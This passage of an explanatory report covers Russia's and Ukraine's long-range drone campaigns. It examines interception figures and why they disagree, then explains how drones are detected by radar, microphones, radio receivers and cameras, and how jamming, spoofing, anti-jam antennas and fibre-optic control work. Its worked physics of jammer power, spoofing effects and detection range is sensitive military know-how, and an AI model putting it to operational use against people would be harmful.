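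But civilians were no safer. UN monitors recorded at least 274 deaths and 1,763 injuries in May, which Welsch calls the highest monthly toll in four years. These figures cover all weapons, including ballistic missiles, of which Ukraine stopped only 26% that month.

Jet-powered Shaheds then reversed the trend. Over the summer Ukraine stopped only 50 to 60% of them, according to Critical Threats. Russia could do more damage with fewer launches, so it stockpiled drones for the winter. In late September President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said Ukraine was stopping 57% of jet-powered Shaheds and 70% of standard drones in large raids, according to NV's *Ukrainian air defenses down record 84% of Russian jet Shahed drones* (2026). The 84% record came from a single 12-hour period, in which Ukraine reported stopping 146 of 174 jet-powered Shaheds.

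The General Staff reported that air defences stopped 66% of jet-powered Shaheds in October. For the week of 22 to 28 November, it reported that they stopped 77%, or 871 of 1,126, according to Центр журналистских расследований's *На этой неделе ПВО обезвредила 83% дронов РФ, которые атаковали Украину* (2026). That left 255 jet-powered Shaheds and roughly 70 other drones, by Vivdych's count. Jet-powered Shaheds therefore made up about 59% of that week's launches but 78% of the drones that the defences failed to stop.

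Ukraine is getting better at stopping jet-powered drones, but they make up a growing share of Russia's launches. In the following week they accounted for more than two-thirds of over 1,750 launches, and the overall interception rate was about 82%, according to Ukrinform's *Сили оборони за тиждень знешкодили понад 900 реактивних «Шахедів»* (2026). Russia has already passed its reported goal of making half of its long-range attack drones jet-powered. Oleksandr Syrskyi, then Ukraine's commander-in-chief, described that goal in June, according to Janes.

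### How far to trust the counts

Nearly all these figures come from the Ukrainian military, which has reasons to show both that its defences work and that it needs more help. *Russian drones flew nearly half of Earth's circumference over Kyiv* (Rannou, 2026) provides a partial check. It reports that Texty counted more than 630 drones over Kyiv between 1 August and 20 October 2026, twice as many as in the same period of 2025. The count supports the claim that the threat to the capital grew, but it does not measure the national interception rate.

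Decoys make the defence look better than it is, because shooting one down raises the interception rate as much as shooting down an armed Shahed. In December 2025, 886 of 5,131 drones, or 17%, hit something. But only 3,065 were attack drones, and if those made all the hits, 29% of them got through.

Analysts also differ over what counts as a hit. Anokhin's interceptions and hits always add up to the number of launches, so his interceptions must include any drone that missed or crashed on its own. The Insider (2026) reported that about 8% of May's drones reached their targets, but that figure is the share that Ukraine did not shoot down or jam. Welsch's count of 458 places hit gives 6%, though several drones may have hit the same place.

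The official totals for October 2026 do not agree:

| Ukrainian tally for October | Launched | Stopped | Drones included |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Staff | 6,473 | 4,859 (75%) | Shaheds only |
| Air Force daily reports | 6,158 | 5,169 (84%) | Shaheds, decoys and other types |
| Defence ministry | Not given | 7,143 | Shaheds, Gerberas and Parodiyas |

The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's total is higher than the number of drones launched in either of the other tallies. The General Staff's percentages, in the Armed Forces of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October* (2026), imply that Russia launched roughly 3,900 jet-powered Shaheds and Ukraine stopped about 2,600, close to the ministry's figure of 2,688. The two tallies would be consistent if the ministry's total also included about 2,200 decoys.

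But then the Air Force's daily reports must be missing more than 2,000 drones, since they include decoys and still show fewer launches than the General Staff. Critical Threats could not explain the discrepancy. The daily reports may leave out some daytime attacks. The 75% rate is still the better guide to the danger from armed drones because it excludes decoys.

Owl Insight counted 2,809 jet-powered Shaheds in November, well below the October figure implied by the General Staff. This does not show that Russia used fewer in November, because Owl Insight describes its series as covering night-time attacks. The count does cast doubt on the Ukrainian prime minister's mid-month forecast of 6,500, reported by Myronyshena (2026) in *Russia could launch 6,500 jet-powered Shahed-type drones at Ukraine in November*. A total of 6,500 would have exceeded Owl Insight's count for drones of every kind.

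### Ukraine's raids on Russia

Ukraine also runs a long-range campaign, mostly with propeller-driven drones that fly a programmed route, much like the Shahed. It mainly targets refineries and other industry, but also ports, ships and airfields. The June 2025 attack on Russian bomber bases used a different method, with drones launched from trucks.

The range of these attacks has grown. In November 2026 Ukrainian drones hit a target almost 3,000 kilometres away, according to Kryzhanivska (2026) in *Ukraine Drone Brief*. Militarnyi's *Deep Strikes in November* (2026) reported that oil and gas sites accounted for nearly half of the deep strikes recorded that month, and that the attacks affected around 60% of Russia's refining capacity. An affected refinery may lose one unit for a few days and keep the rest running, so the figure shows how much of the industry Ukraine can reach but doesn't measure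 how much fuel Russia has lost.

Kyiv Dialogue's *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol. XVIII* announced a database of 1,500 successful Ukrainian airstrikes on Russia. Even if the database is reliable, calculating a success rate also requires the number of drones launched.

Russia's defence ministry publishes only the number of drones it says it has destroyed. Kommersant's *В ноябре над Россией сбили 15,8 тыс. дронов* (2026) reports that the ministry's total for 2026 had passed 122,000 by the end of November. The ministry claimed a record of about 19,000 in October and 15,800 in November, including 1,441 in a single night. Ukraine does not say how many drones it launches, so nobody outside the two governments can calculate Russia's interception rate.

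If the Russian figures were accurate, Ukraine would have sent more than twice as many drones in November as Owl Insight counted from Russia. Owl Insight considers the Russian data almost certainly "heavily manipulated", since videos on social media keep showing drones hitting their targets. The totals may still roughly show the trend. The ministry's daily average rose from 118 at the start of the year to more than four times that by November.

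Russia defends its cities and industry with long-range S-400 missiles, shorter-range Pantsir vehicles that carry guns and missiles, and jamming. It has far more territory to cover than Ukraine, and a battery that guards a refinery cannot also protect troops near the front. Ukraine also attacks these defences, and its defence ministry claimed hits on 19 Russian air-defence, radar and electronic warfare systems in October.

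Ukraine also tries to destroy Shaheds before launch by striking factories and their suppliers. Unmanned Airspace quotes an assessment that the strikes restricted production and that launches "declined steadily" from August 2025, but Anokhin's monthly figures show launches rising from 4,128 in August to 5,643 in September and staying above 5,000 for the rest of the year. He suggests that production had reached its limit or that Russia was short of parts, and Ukrainian strikes could have contributed to either. If so, the effect did not last, because Russia set a new record the following May. Ukrainian intelligence now estimates that Russia builds 3,000 jet-powered drones a month.

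## Detecting and tracking drones

To stop any of these drones, a defender has to find it and then track it long enough to act. Most defences rely on radar, radio receivers, microphones and cameras. Each detects a different sign of the drone, so one sensor may pick up a drone that another misses.

### Radar

A radar sends out radio waves and picks up their echo. The delay gives the target's distance, the direction of the beam gives its bearing, and the Doppler shift gives its speed towards or away from the radar. Radar works at night and in most weather, and usually reaches much farther than the other sensors.

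How far it reaches depends on the target's radar cross-section, an area that describes how strongly the target reflects radio waves. The waves weaken with the square of the distance on the way out, and the echo does the same on the way back. The returning signal is therefore proportional to σ/R⁴, where σ is the cross-section and R the distance. Because a radar needs a certain minimum signal, its detection range grows only with the fourth root of the cross-section:

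R₂ = R₁ × (σ₂/σ₁)^¼

A radar that detects a target with a radar cross-section of 1 square metre at 40 kilometres would detect one of 0.01 square metres at 40 × 0.01^¼, or about 12.6 kilometres. The table shows how much warning that leaves if the drone flies straight at the radar.

| Cross-section | Detection range | Warning at 180 km/h | Warning at 650 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m² | 40 km | 13 minutes | 3 minutes 40 seconds |
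| 0.12 m² | 23.5 km | 8 minutes | 2 minutes 10 seconds |
| 0.01 m² | 12.6 km | 4 minutes | 70 seconds |

The middle row uses the average cross-section of a six-rotor drone tracked over a test site in North Carolina (Dickerson, Kearney and colleagues, 2025, *Fusion of Cellular ISAC and Passive RF Sensing for UAV Detection*). Individual readings ran from 0.0066 to 0.549 square metres, partly because a drone's reflection varies with the viewing angle. The radar in the example would therefore detect that one drone at anything from 11 to 34 kilometres. Doubling the range with a stronger transmitter takes 16 times the power.

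The curve of the earth also limits detection range. With heights in metres, the distance to the radar horizon in kilometres is roughly 4.1 × (√radar height + √target height). A radar on a 10-metre mast can detect a drone flying at 100 metres from no more than about 54 kilometres away, and one at 30 metres from no more than about 36. Hills and trees shorten this further. The range of a small radar is usually limited more by the drone's weak echo, and that of a large one by the horizon.

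UNITED24 Media's *Russia Sends Hundreds of Drones and Missiles at Ukraine a Day* gives ranges of up to 100 kilometres for Ukraine's Swedish Giraffe radars and 10 to 35 kilometres for its smaller RADA sets. In late November 2026, Ukraine's air force showed a Swedish Saab 340 radar aircraft for the first time. From an altitude of 6,000 metres, it can track targets 300 to 400 kilometres away. That fits the horizon formula, by which a drone flying at 100 metres would come into view at about 360 kilometres. Radar coverage of the country is still far from complete.

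Radars commonly mistake birds for drones. The Ukrainian CD-T10, a radar with a range of 15 kilometres, tells them apart by size, speed and flight path, according to Euromaidan Press' *One radar to rule them all*. Radars can also miss a hovering drone because it looks like a fixed object. They reveal their position when they transmit, and Russia destroyed many of Ukraine's radars early in the invasion.

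### Radio receivers

A radio receiver picks up the signals between a drone and its pilot without transmitting anything. Many drones send short bursts that hop between frequencies in a regular pattern, which software can compare with a library of patterns from known drone types. *Intelligent Multimodal Multi-Sensor Fusion-Based UAV Identification, Localization, and Countermeasures* (Tao, Gao and colleagues, 2025) adds that tiny flaws in a transmitter can identify an individual drone.

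A receiver with several antennas can measure a signal's direction. Separate receivers can instead locate the transmitter by comparing when the signal reached each of them. Radio waves travel 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so this requires very accurate clocks. The receivers in the North Carolina test could locate transmitters within about 2 kilometres.

The method fails if the drone transmits no radio signal. A Shahed on a programmed route may send nothing, and a fibre-optic drone sends everything through its cable. Fibre-optic drones now make up 70% of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth, Vivdych (2026) reported in *20% to 70%*. Russia flies them too, though this figure doesn't cover its drones. Receivers can also mistake other radios for drones, as in the exercise where a counter-drone system shut down a squadron's communications.

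### Microphones and the Sky Fortress network

A propeller hums at a pitch that depends on how often a blade passes a given point. *EchoHawk* (Shulman, 2026), which describes an open-source system for detecting drones by sound, gives the frequency as the number of blades multiplied by the revolutions per minute and divided by 60. A two-bladed propeller turning 6,000 times a minute therefore hums at 200 hertz, with fainter overtones at 400, 600 and so on. Software looks for these evenly spaced frequencies.

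Sound loses 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, and air absorbs high frequencies faster than low ones. From far away, only the lowest part of a drone's hum remains, at the frequencies where trucks and generators are also loudest, and wind can drown it out altogether. The Ukrainian company ARes claims its acoustic system detects FPV drones at 200 to 300 metres and Shaheds at up to 5 kilometres, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Developed the ARes Acoustic System for Targeting Drones and Missiles*.

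Sound also travels slowly, taking almost 15 seconds to cover 5 kilometres. In that time, a propeller-driven Shahed moves about 700 metres and a jet-powered one flying at 600 km/h moves about 2.4 kilometres. Software has to correct for this delay, or the crew will look in the wrong part of the sky.

Ukraine's Sky Fortress network began in 2022 as a way to find cruise missiles that flew too low for radar, and it proved well suited to detecting the noisy Shahed drone. *Mobility Matters* (Davis, 2024), an article in the US Army's air defence journal, describes a sensor with a dish about the size of a satellite television dish that focuses sound on a microphone, and a box beside it that holds an Android phone and a backup battery. Technicians fix the units to mobile-phone masts, where they are high up and easy to service. Newer versions use purpose-built electronics instead of the phone.

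Ukraine's Sky Fortress network had almost 10,000 sensors in July 2024, each costing under $500, according to Defense One's *Ukraine's cheap sensors are helping troops fight off waves of Russian drones* (2024). By mid-2025 it had 14,000, costing $400 to $1,000 each, according to UNITED24 Media's *Sky Fortress*. NATO had agreed to pay for 15,000 more, partly to replace the oldest ones.

At those prices, 14,000 sensors cost between $5.6 million and $14 million. In Euromaidan Press' *"It's crazy!" NATO marvels at Ukraine's cheap acoustic sensor system*, Tom Goffus, a senior NATO official, put the cost of covering the whole country at under €50 million. His figure may include installation, communications and software, or it may be a high upper limit.

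A single simple microphone can detect a nearby drone but not locate it. Several microphones can locate it from differences in when its sound reaches each one. If the sound reaches one microphone five seconds before another, the drone was about 1.7 kilometres closer to the first. The points on the map that fit that difference form a curve. A third microphone adds another curve, and the drone was where the two cross. Repeating the calculation as the drone moves gives its course and speed.

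Zvook, a smaller Ukrainian network, has worked on a four-microphone unit that finds the direction of a sound to within about 5 degrees, according to Militarnyi's *NATO Shows Interest in Ukrainian Acoustic Detection Networks for Air Defense*. At 5 kilometres, that is an error of about 440 metres to either side, so two such units could give a rough position.

These methods need sensors close together. If Ukraine spread 14,000 of them evenly over the roughly 480,000 square kilometres it controls, there would be one per 34 square kilometres. With the 5-kilometre range that ARes claims for its system, a Shahed would usually be within range of two or three sensors. That is barely enough to locate it, which helps explain why Ukraine wants more. Small drones are even harder to locate because microphones pick them up only at close range. *Arcani plans to test HARK acoustic sensor in Ukraine* (Rozouvan,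 2026) quotes Harry Howe, the head of Arcani, a British company developing an acoustic sensor for FPV drones, as saying that the microphones Zvook first used did not work very well against them.

Computers combine the acoustic tracks with radar data and send the drone's path to mobile fire teams, who follow it on a tablet. An operations centre directs several teams to where the drone is expected to pass, and the teams search that part of the sky with spotlights or thermal sights. General James Hecker, then commander of US air forces in Europe, said in 2024 that someone with six hours of training could shoot the drones down this way, according to ITC.ua's *In Ukraine 9,500 phones detect Shaheds by sound*.

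In one large attack, the network helped Ukraine stop 80 of 84 drones. By mid-2025, Ukraine was tracking 20% of the targets entering its airspace by sound alone. When Russia changed the sound of its drones, the system's accuracy dropped by only 3%, and its developers soon retrained the software.

All of that was before Russia began using jet-powered Shaheds in large numbers. Goffus described coverage only up to 1,000 metres, and the newest of these drones can fly far higher. Their speed can also cut a fire team's reaction time from about a minute to as little as six seconds, according to Katola (2026), in *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills*.

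### Cameras

A camera can show what kind of object a radar or microphone has detected, and sometimes whether it carries a warhead. But a small drone covers very few pixels at a distance. An image 1,920 pixels wide with a 60-degree view spans about 1,150 metres at a distance of one kilometre, so a 30-centimetre FPV drone fills half a pixel. A zoom lens with a 5-degree view spreads the same drone over six or seven pixels but covers only a narrow strip of sky. Defenders therefore usually need another sensor to point the camera, and they can still point it at the wrong drone, as the crew did at Tower 22.

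Infrared cameras record heat, so they work in the dark, but their pictures have less contrast and detail than those from visible-light cameras. Cloud and fog can hide the target from both types. *Vision-Based Anti Unmanned Aerial Technology* (Ding, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reviews image collections that researchers use to train detection software. In one collection, the average drone fills 0.02% of the picture. Birds, helicopters and aeroplanes are the main false targets, and warm buildings and hillsides add more in infrared.

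Event cameras may avoid some of these problems. Each pixel records changes in brightness as they happen, with time stamps in millionths of a second, rather than the camera taking whole pictures at intervals. A spinning propeller makes pixels flicker at a regular rate. In *Real-Time Drone Detection in Event Cameras via Per-Pixel Frequency Analysis*, Bezick and Sahin (2026) present software that looks for this flicker, much as acoustic software looks for the hum. They compared it with YOLO, a widely used neural network for finding objects in images, which they trained on pictures built from event-camera data.

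Their measure, the F1 score, combines the share of drones found with the share of detections that were correct. Over 2,580 frames the flicker method scored 91% and YOLO about 67%. It was also faster, at 2.4 milliseconds per frame against 12.4. But the two did about equally well with a single drone 10 metres away. The gap came mostly from three harder tests:

| Test | Flicker method | YOLO |
|---|---|---|
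| Two drones | 94% | 10% |
| Drone 300 metres away | 73% | 0% |
| Drone in front of moving cars | 47% | 0% |

YOLO was trained on only a few short videos of one drone model, so a larger training set might have narrowed the gap. The flicker method also had weaknesses. Car wheels and fences produced patterns similar to those of propellers, the 300-metre test needed a telephoto lens, and accuracy fell when the camera viewed the propellers edge-on. Jiang, He and colleagues (2026), in *AE-UAV*, mounted an event camera on a flying drone and found that detectors did worst at night and when the target came head-on, which are both common conditions for an interceptor drone chasing a Shahed.

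### Putting the tracks together

An operator with four screens may see four different versions of the same raid. Air-picture software is designed to merge them into one map. It can combine the raw signals, which keeps the most information but also the most noise. It can extract features such as pitch, speed and shape from each sensor's data and analyze them together. Or it can process each sensor's data separately to identify targets and then combine the results.

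For a moving target, a common tool is the Kalman filter. It predicts where the drone should be from its last position and speed, then corrects the prediction when a measurement arrives:

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

K is a number between 0 and 1 that increases with the uncertainty of the prediction and decreases with the uncertainty of the measurement. Suppose the filter predicts that a drone is at 1,000 metres, with a typical error of 20 metres, and a radar with a typical error of 10 metres measures it at 1,030 metres. K is 20²/(20² + 10²), or 0.8, so the new estimate is 1,024 metres. If no measurement arrives, the filter continues the track using the prediction alone.

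Dickerson and colleagues used such a filter to combine measurements from one radar and four radio receivers on towers. They discarded measurements implausibly far from the filter's prediction, and radar readings from beyond 800 metres, where errors rose sharply. The test drone carried a satellite receiver that recorded its true position.

| Track | Average error | Share of flight covered |
|---|---|---|
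| Radio receivers, unscreened | 472 m | 95% |
| Radio receivers, screened | 26 m | 58% |
| Radar, unscreened | 26 m | 100% |
| Radar, screened | 21 m | 77% |
| Combined | 22 m | 100% |

Screening made both sensors more accurate but left gaps, and combining them closed the gaps. Compared with the unscreened radar, the combination reduced the average error by only about 4 metres, though it cut the largest error from 196 to 109 metres. The drone transmitted a test signal throughout for the receivers to find, which an enemy would not do.

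When many drones are in the air, software must also group the measurements that come from the same drone. Grouping too strictly can make one drone appear as two, while grouping too loosely can merge two drones into one, so the second may go unnoticed. This is harder with microphones because they cannot easily separate the drones in a group.

Ukraine's military widely uses Sky Map, made by the company behind Sky Fortress. The program combines radar and other sensor data with video feeds, and crews use it to coordinate interceptor drones. The US military installed it at Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia in spring 2026 after Iranian attacks, according to The Kathmandu Post's *US turns to Ukrainian counter-drone tech after Iran attacks, sources say* (2026). Connecting equipment from different makers takes time. Lithuania began deploying a pilot version of Sky Fortress in October 2026, after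 delays that its military chief blamed partly on adapting the system to American equipment, according to Militarnyi's *Lithuania Deploys Ukrainian SkyFortress Acoustic Drone Detection System* (2026).

### Why test scores can mislead

Published detectors often score above 95%, but the way researchers divide their data can inflate these scores. Shulman used a public collection of drone sounds in which 1,332 files came from only 257 recording sessions. If files from one session end up in both the training and the test data, a problem called data leakage, the software can score well by recognising the background noise or the particular drone instead of learning what drones generally sound like.

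Shulman measured the effect by testing the same software twice, the second time keeping each session entirely in either the training data or the test data. With the threshold set to allow false alarms on 5% of the other sounds, a random forest, which is simpler than a neural network, found 93.7% of the drones with the leak and 87.5% without it. The share it missed therefore doubled from about 6% to 12.5%. A neural network's detection rate fell much less, from 97.9% to 96.8%.

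Even the corrected scores are probably higher than they would be on a battlefield. The non-drone sounds were speech and everyday noises, which are easier than a truck to distinguish from a drone. *EchoHawk* includes a harder test against vehicles, but it uses computer-generated sound. The random forest classified about 86% of the clips in that test correctly.

A dataset can also give misleading results without any leak. *DroneShield-AI* (2026) reports 98% accuracy for an acoustic detector, but a method using only four simple statistics reached 93% on the same data. The recordings without drones came from unrelated collections, so the software could tell the two groups apart by how they were recorded.

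Another problem with some tests of combined sensors is that the sensors did not all record the same objects. Larrat (2025), in *A Multimodal Transformer Approach for UAV Detection and Aerial Object Recognition*, reports 98% accuracy for a neural network that uses radar, sound, video and infrared. But the data came from two separate collections, some kinds of object appeared in only some sensors' data, and in one collection no drone was more than 200 metres away. *DroneShield-AI* gives no combined score because its radio, sound and video data did not show the same drones at the same time. The North Carolina experiment covers only one drone, but it is better evidence of what combining sensors achieves because its sensors followed the same flight.

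### Missed drones and false alarms

Every detector has a threshold for raising an alarm. A lower threshold catches more drones but also causes more false alarms from birds, trucks and radios. The table gives Shulman's corrected results at three settings. The last column assumes a sensor that makes one decision a second, with no drones around.

| Other sounds that trigger an alarm | Drones found, random forest | Drones found, neural network | False alarms per hour |
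|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 72.3% | 93.8% | 36 |
| 5% | 87.5% | 96.8% | 180 |
| 10% | 92.4% | 97.5% | 360 |

Even the strictest of these settings would be useless for a national network, because 14,000 sensors would produce about 140 false alarms every second. Software can reduce false alarms by requiring several seconds of sound or detections from neighbouring sensors. If two sensors' errors were independent, both would raise a false alarm only once in 10,000 decisions. But both would also have to detect a real drone, which would lower the neural network's detection rate from 93.8% to about 88%. Errors are also rarely independent, since one motorbike or thunderstorm can trigger several sensors.

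Davis writes that Sky Fortress's software achieved a false-positive rate of zero, but he does not give the share of drones it missed. Without that share, the rate means little, because a detector can reach zero on a test set by flagging only the clearest signals.

A detector's best setting depends on what its alarm triggers. A false alarm that sends people to a shelter disturbs their sleep, but one that leads a crew to fire at the wrong object may kill someone. Too many false alarms are also dangerous because crews learn to ignore them.

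### Telling friend from foe

Sensors can often identify an object as a drone, and sometimes identify the model, without showing whose it is. Both armies fly the same Chinese quadcopters, which look, sound and transmit alike. Crewed military aircraft usually carry a device that answers a coded radio query, but putting one on every cheap drone would add cost and weight, and the replies could help the enemy find the drone.

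Crewed aircraft can also be shot down by their own side. On 1 October 2026, a Russian Su-35 fighter shot down a Russian Mi-8 helicopter over the Voronezh region, according to Militarnyi's *Russian Mi-8 Lost on October 1 After Being Shot Down* (2026).

Defenders therefore judge a drone largely by its behaviour, as the American brigade did under its looser firing rule, and by what their own side tells them. Shared software can mark friendly drones if their crews report each flight and the drones stay on course. Keeping track of friendly drones has become harder as Ukraine launches more interceptors, which fly fast through the same airspace as their targets.

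Knowing where a drone came from does not always show whether it is dangerous. Ukrainian drones have reportedly strayed into Lithuania after Russian electronic warfare confused or diverted them, according to Warsight's *A closer look at Lithuania's Sky Fortress acoustic drone detector system* (2026). A Lithuanian crew that correctly identified such a drone as Ukrainian would still have to decide whether to shoot it down.

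## Jamming, and drones built to resist it

Radio signals can reveal a drone, and they can also be used to stop it. Electronic warfare uses radio transmissions to disrupt an enemy's equipment, mainly by jamming and spoofing. It uses no ammunition, so it suits a country short of missiles. *Cum au ajuns rachetele rusești să confunde Kievul cu Lima* (Ilie, 2026) links Ukraine's use of it against Russian raids to a severe shortage of conventional air defences.

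### The signals a drone needs

| Signal | Path | If the drone or pilot loses it |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Pilot to drone | The drone does whatever its software prescribes, such as flying on or turning back. A simple FPV drone usually crashes. |
| Video | Drone to pilot | The drone still obeys commands, but the pilot cannot see where it is going. |
| Satellite navigation | Satellites to drone | A Shahed continues by inertial navigation and may miss. Many FPV drones don't use satellites at all. |

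A drone's programmed response to jamming can be a weakness. Laichter and Moroziuk (2026), in *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained*, interviewed a Ukrainian officer with the call sign "Secret", whose unit jams Russian drones near the Belarusian border and at the front. When jammed, some drones turn back to the last place where they had a stable signal, then come forward again when the jamming stops. The unit can therefore keep a drone circling until it runs out of fuel by switching the jammer on and off.

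### Why the nearer transmitter usually wins

A jammer has to overpower the wanted signal at the receiver. In open space, a radio signal's strength falls with the square of the distance it has travelled. If the pilot and the jammer use similar antennas and the same frequency, then at the drone:

jammer's signal ÷ pilot's signal = (jammer's power ÷ pilot's power) × (distance to pilot ÷ distance to jammer)²

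Suppose they are 10 kilometres apart, each transmits with 1 watt, and the drone flies straight from the pilot towards the jammer.

| Distance from pilot | Distance from jammer | Stronger signal at the drone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 9 km | Pilot's, 81 times stronger |
| 5 km | 5 km | Equal |
| 9 km | 1 km | Jammer's, 81 times stronger |

A 10-watt jammer's signal would match the pilot's when the drone was only 2.4 kilometres from the pilot. But if the jammer had to spread those 10 watts over ten channels, it would have 1 watt on each, and the two signals would again be equal at the halfway point. Real links don't fail exactly where the signals are equal, and hills can block either signal.

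The video link is harder to jam from beside the target because its receiver is with the pilot. When the drone nears the target, it and the jammer are about equally far from that receiver, so the jammer needs more power or a better antenna to drown out the drone's signal.

Satellite navigation is much easier to jam. The satellites are about 20,000 kilometres away, and a GPS satellite's beam is roughly as strong as a 500-watt transmitter radiating in all directions. At the drone, the signal from a 10-watt jammer 20 kilometres away would be about 20,000 times stronger. Receivers can pick the satellite's known pattern out of much stronger noise, but strong enough jamming still blocks it.

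A jammer can also imitate the form of the drone's signal instead of sending plain noise. Secret compares this to playing a second rapper over Eminem at the same speed, so the listener cannot follow the words.

### The cost to the jammer's own side

Jamming affects every receiver in range that uses the jammed frequencies. Both armies fly drones with similar commercial radios, so a jammer that protects a trench from Russian drones can also bring down a Ukrainian one. In Jajcay's records, Ukrainian jamming accounted for roughly one in eleven of the drones his team lost to jamming.

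Jamming can also cut off friendly soldiers' radios. To avoid this, units can agree when and on which frequencies to jam, but an enemy drone may arrive during a gap in the jamming. Leaving the jammer on all the time gives off a steady signal that the enemy can use to locate and attack it.

Jamming becomes a bigger problem as Ukraine relies more on interceptor drones, because most of them need a radio link to a pilot. Euromaidan Press' *Russia is bolting jammers onto its Shahed drones* reports that Russia now fits some Shaheds with jammers to fend off interceptors.

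### Spoofing and its side effects

Spoofing imitates the signals of navigation satellites. Once a receiver accepts the false signals, it calculates the wrong position, and the autopilot corrects an error that does not exist. If the receiver places the drone 5 kilometres north of its true position, the autopilot will steer it 5 kilometres too far south.

Ukraine's Pokrova system uses spoofing over large areas, according to Terzi and Khomovska (2026) in a study for the Snake Island Institute, a Ukrainian defence research group. During a Russian attack on 5 September 2024, some drones reportedly lost their position, while others turned back towards Russia or flew towards Belarus. Spoofing has also made some Shaheds land, as Trench Art's *Ukrainians Are Secretly Taking Control Of Russia's Shahed Drones* (2025) describes.

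Spoofing can also replace the pilot's commands. For a time, Secret's unit sent Russian drones a false order to reconnect to their operator. The drones dropped their connection, failed to make a new one and fell to the ground.

Civilian receivers accept the false satellite signals too. During air-raid alerts, some Ukrainians' phones show the wrong location. Aircraft and ships use the same satellites, and the interference reaches far beyond Ukraine. In spring 2024, the airline Finnair suspended flights to Tartu in Estonia for a month after interference prevented two of its aircraft from landing there. Estonia blamed Russia. Ships broadcast their satellite position so that others can avoid them, and spoofing makes them appear in the wrong place. In 2017, about 20 ships in the Black Sea found that their equipment placed them at an airport. Crews have other ways to navigate, so interference usually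 causes a diversion or extra work, but the risk of an accident rises in bad weather and crowded waters.

### How many drones electronic warfare stops

The clearest figures for long-range drones come from two nights in 2024. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment* (2024) cites Ukrainian Air Force reports that attribute the "lost" drones to electronic warfare:

| Raid | Launched | Shot down | "Lost" to electronic warfare |
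|---|---|---|---|
| 2 October 2024 | 105 | 78 | 23 (22%) |
| 1–2 December 2024 | 110 | 52 | 50 (45%) |

The institute considered the increase part of a wider trend that autumn. But a drone can also disappear because its engine fails or it runs out of fuel, and the December total explicitly includes decoys. If the December raid contained more decoys than the October one, better jamming may not explain all of the increase.

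Later reports often combine drones shot down and drones suppressed by electronic warfare into one total. After a raid in December 2025, for example, the Air Force said it had shot down or suppressed 417 of 466 Shaheds and decoys. Such totals don't show how many drones electronic warfare stopped.

Jamming may have become less effective during 2025, but the evidence is indirect. The share of drones that hit something rose that year, which Anokhin attributes partly to better navigation antennas, but also to cameras and modems, targets closer to the front, and the sheer number of drones.

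Claims from the front are much higher. 7th Air Assault Corps' *95% of enemy drones neutralized by EW systems* (2025) puts the Ukrainian corps' own success at "up to 95%". That figure is a maximum, not an average, and the corps published it on a day honouring electronic warfare troops. Ukraine's 413th Regiment was more specific, reporting that it suppressed 696 drones in 19 days, 646 of them FPV drones, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian unit downs 696 Russian drones in 19 days without firing shot*. The article does not include the number that got past.

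Jajcay's figure for Russian jamming, 31% of sorties, is better evidence because his team knew how many drones it had launched and had no reason to exaggerate Russian success. But the figure dates from 2024 and 2025 and applies only to radio-controlled drones in one sector.

### New frequencies, relays and antennas

The simplest response to jamming is to change frequency. A drone that hops between channels forces the jammer to spread its power across them or follow the hops. Armies also move their links to frequencies that enemy jammers do not cover. Terzi and Khomovska note that electronic warfare units must find out which frequencies and protocols a drone uses before they can jam it, so each change gives the drone's side some time.

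Relays strengthen the signal reaching a drone by bringing the transmitter closer. A relay 2 kilometres away delivers a signal 25 times as strong as an equally powerful transmitter 10 kilometres away. In a mesh network, a message can take another route if jamming blocks one. Russia has used mesh networks and carrier drones to extend its reach since late 2025, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia's Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026). Both became more important when SpaceX cut off Russian users of Starlink in February 2026.

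The main protection against satellite-navigation jamming is the multi-element antenna, which Russia fits to its Shaheds. A jammer's signal reaches each element at a slightly different moment, and a processor uses these differences to cancel it. An antenna with N elements can generally cancel jamming from up to N − 1 directions, so the defender needs more jammers, spread around the drone's route.

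In autumn 2026, a 32-element antenna turned up in a downed Geran-4. Militarnyi's *32-Element CRPA Antenna, Likely Manufactured in Alabuga, Was Found in Downed Geran-4* (2026) describes it as two 16-element antennas in one unit, each for a different satellite frequency. It can therefore block jamming from about 15 directions on each frequency rather than 31, but defenders now have to jam both frequencies. Factory markings suggest that Russia has begun making or assembling these antennas itself, which could reduce its dependence on Chinese suppliers. Mukhina's *Russia is working to modernize its weapons on every front* (2026) reported that Russia was also expected to introduce 20-element antennas in September.

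Jamming can still work against drones with these antennas, but it costs more. Ukraine now needs roughly twice as many jammers to stop each upgraded Shahed, according to officials and experts cited in *Russia is giving its drones bigger antennas to beat Ukrainian jamming* (Livingstone, 2026).

### Fibre-optic drones

Radio jamming cannot break the link to a fibre-optic drone, because commands and video travel as light through a glass fibre that unwinds from a spool on the drone. The picture also stays clear when the drone drops behind a hill or building.

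Russia was the first to use fiber-optic drones widely. Observers spotted its KVN model in August 2024, according to UNITED24 Media's *Can fiber-optic drones be stopped*. Many of the early attacks were in Russia's Kursk region, which Ukrainian troops had just entered, though this finding rests on videos that Russian war bloggers chose to publish and is only a rough guide. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, finds that the drones helped make Ukraine's position in Kursk unsustainable before it withdrew in March 2025. Ukraine lost 25% more vehicles there than Russia did, an unusual ratio in this war.

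The main drawback of fibre-optic control is the cable's weight. Ordinary coated fibre is about a quarter of a millimetre thick and weighs roughly 70 grams per kilometre, so 20 kilometres of it weighs about 1.4 kilograms without the spool. That is almost as much as the largest explosive charge a typical FPV drone carries. A longer range requires a bigger drone or a smaller warhead. Russia's Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing attack drone, reportedly reaches about 30 kilometres on fibre, and RUSI's *Fibre-optic drones reshaped the war in Ukraine* (2026) mentions cables of up to 50 kilometres. In November 2026, Russia stepped up its use of fibre-optic Molniyas, which fly at about 50 metres and are hard to detect, according to NV's *Russia deploys fiber-optic Molniya drones flying at 50 meters, immune to jamming* (2026).

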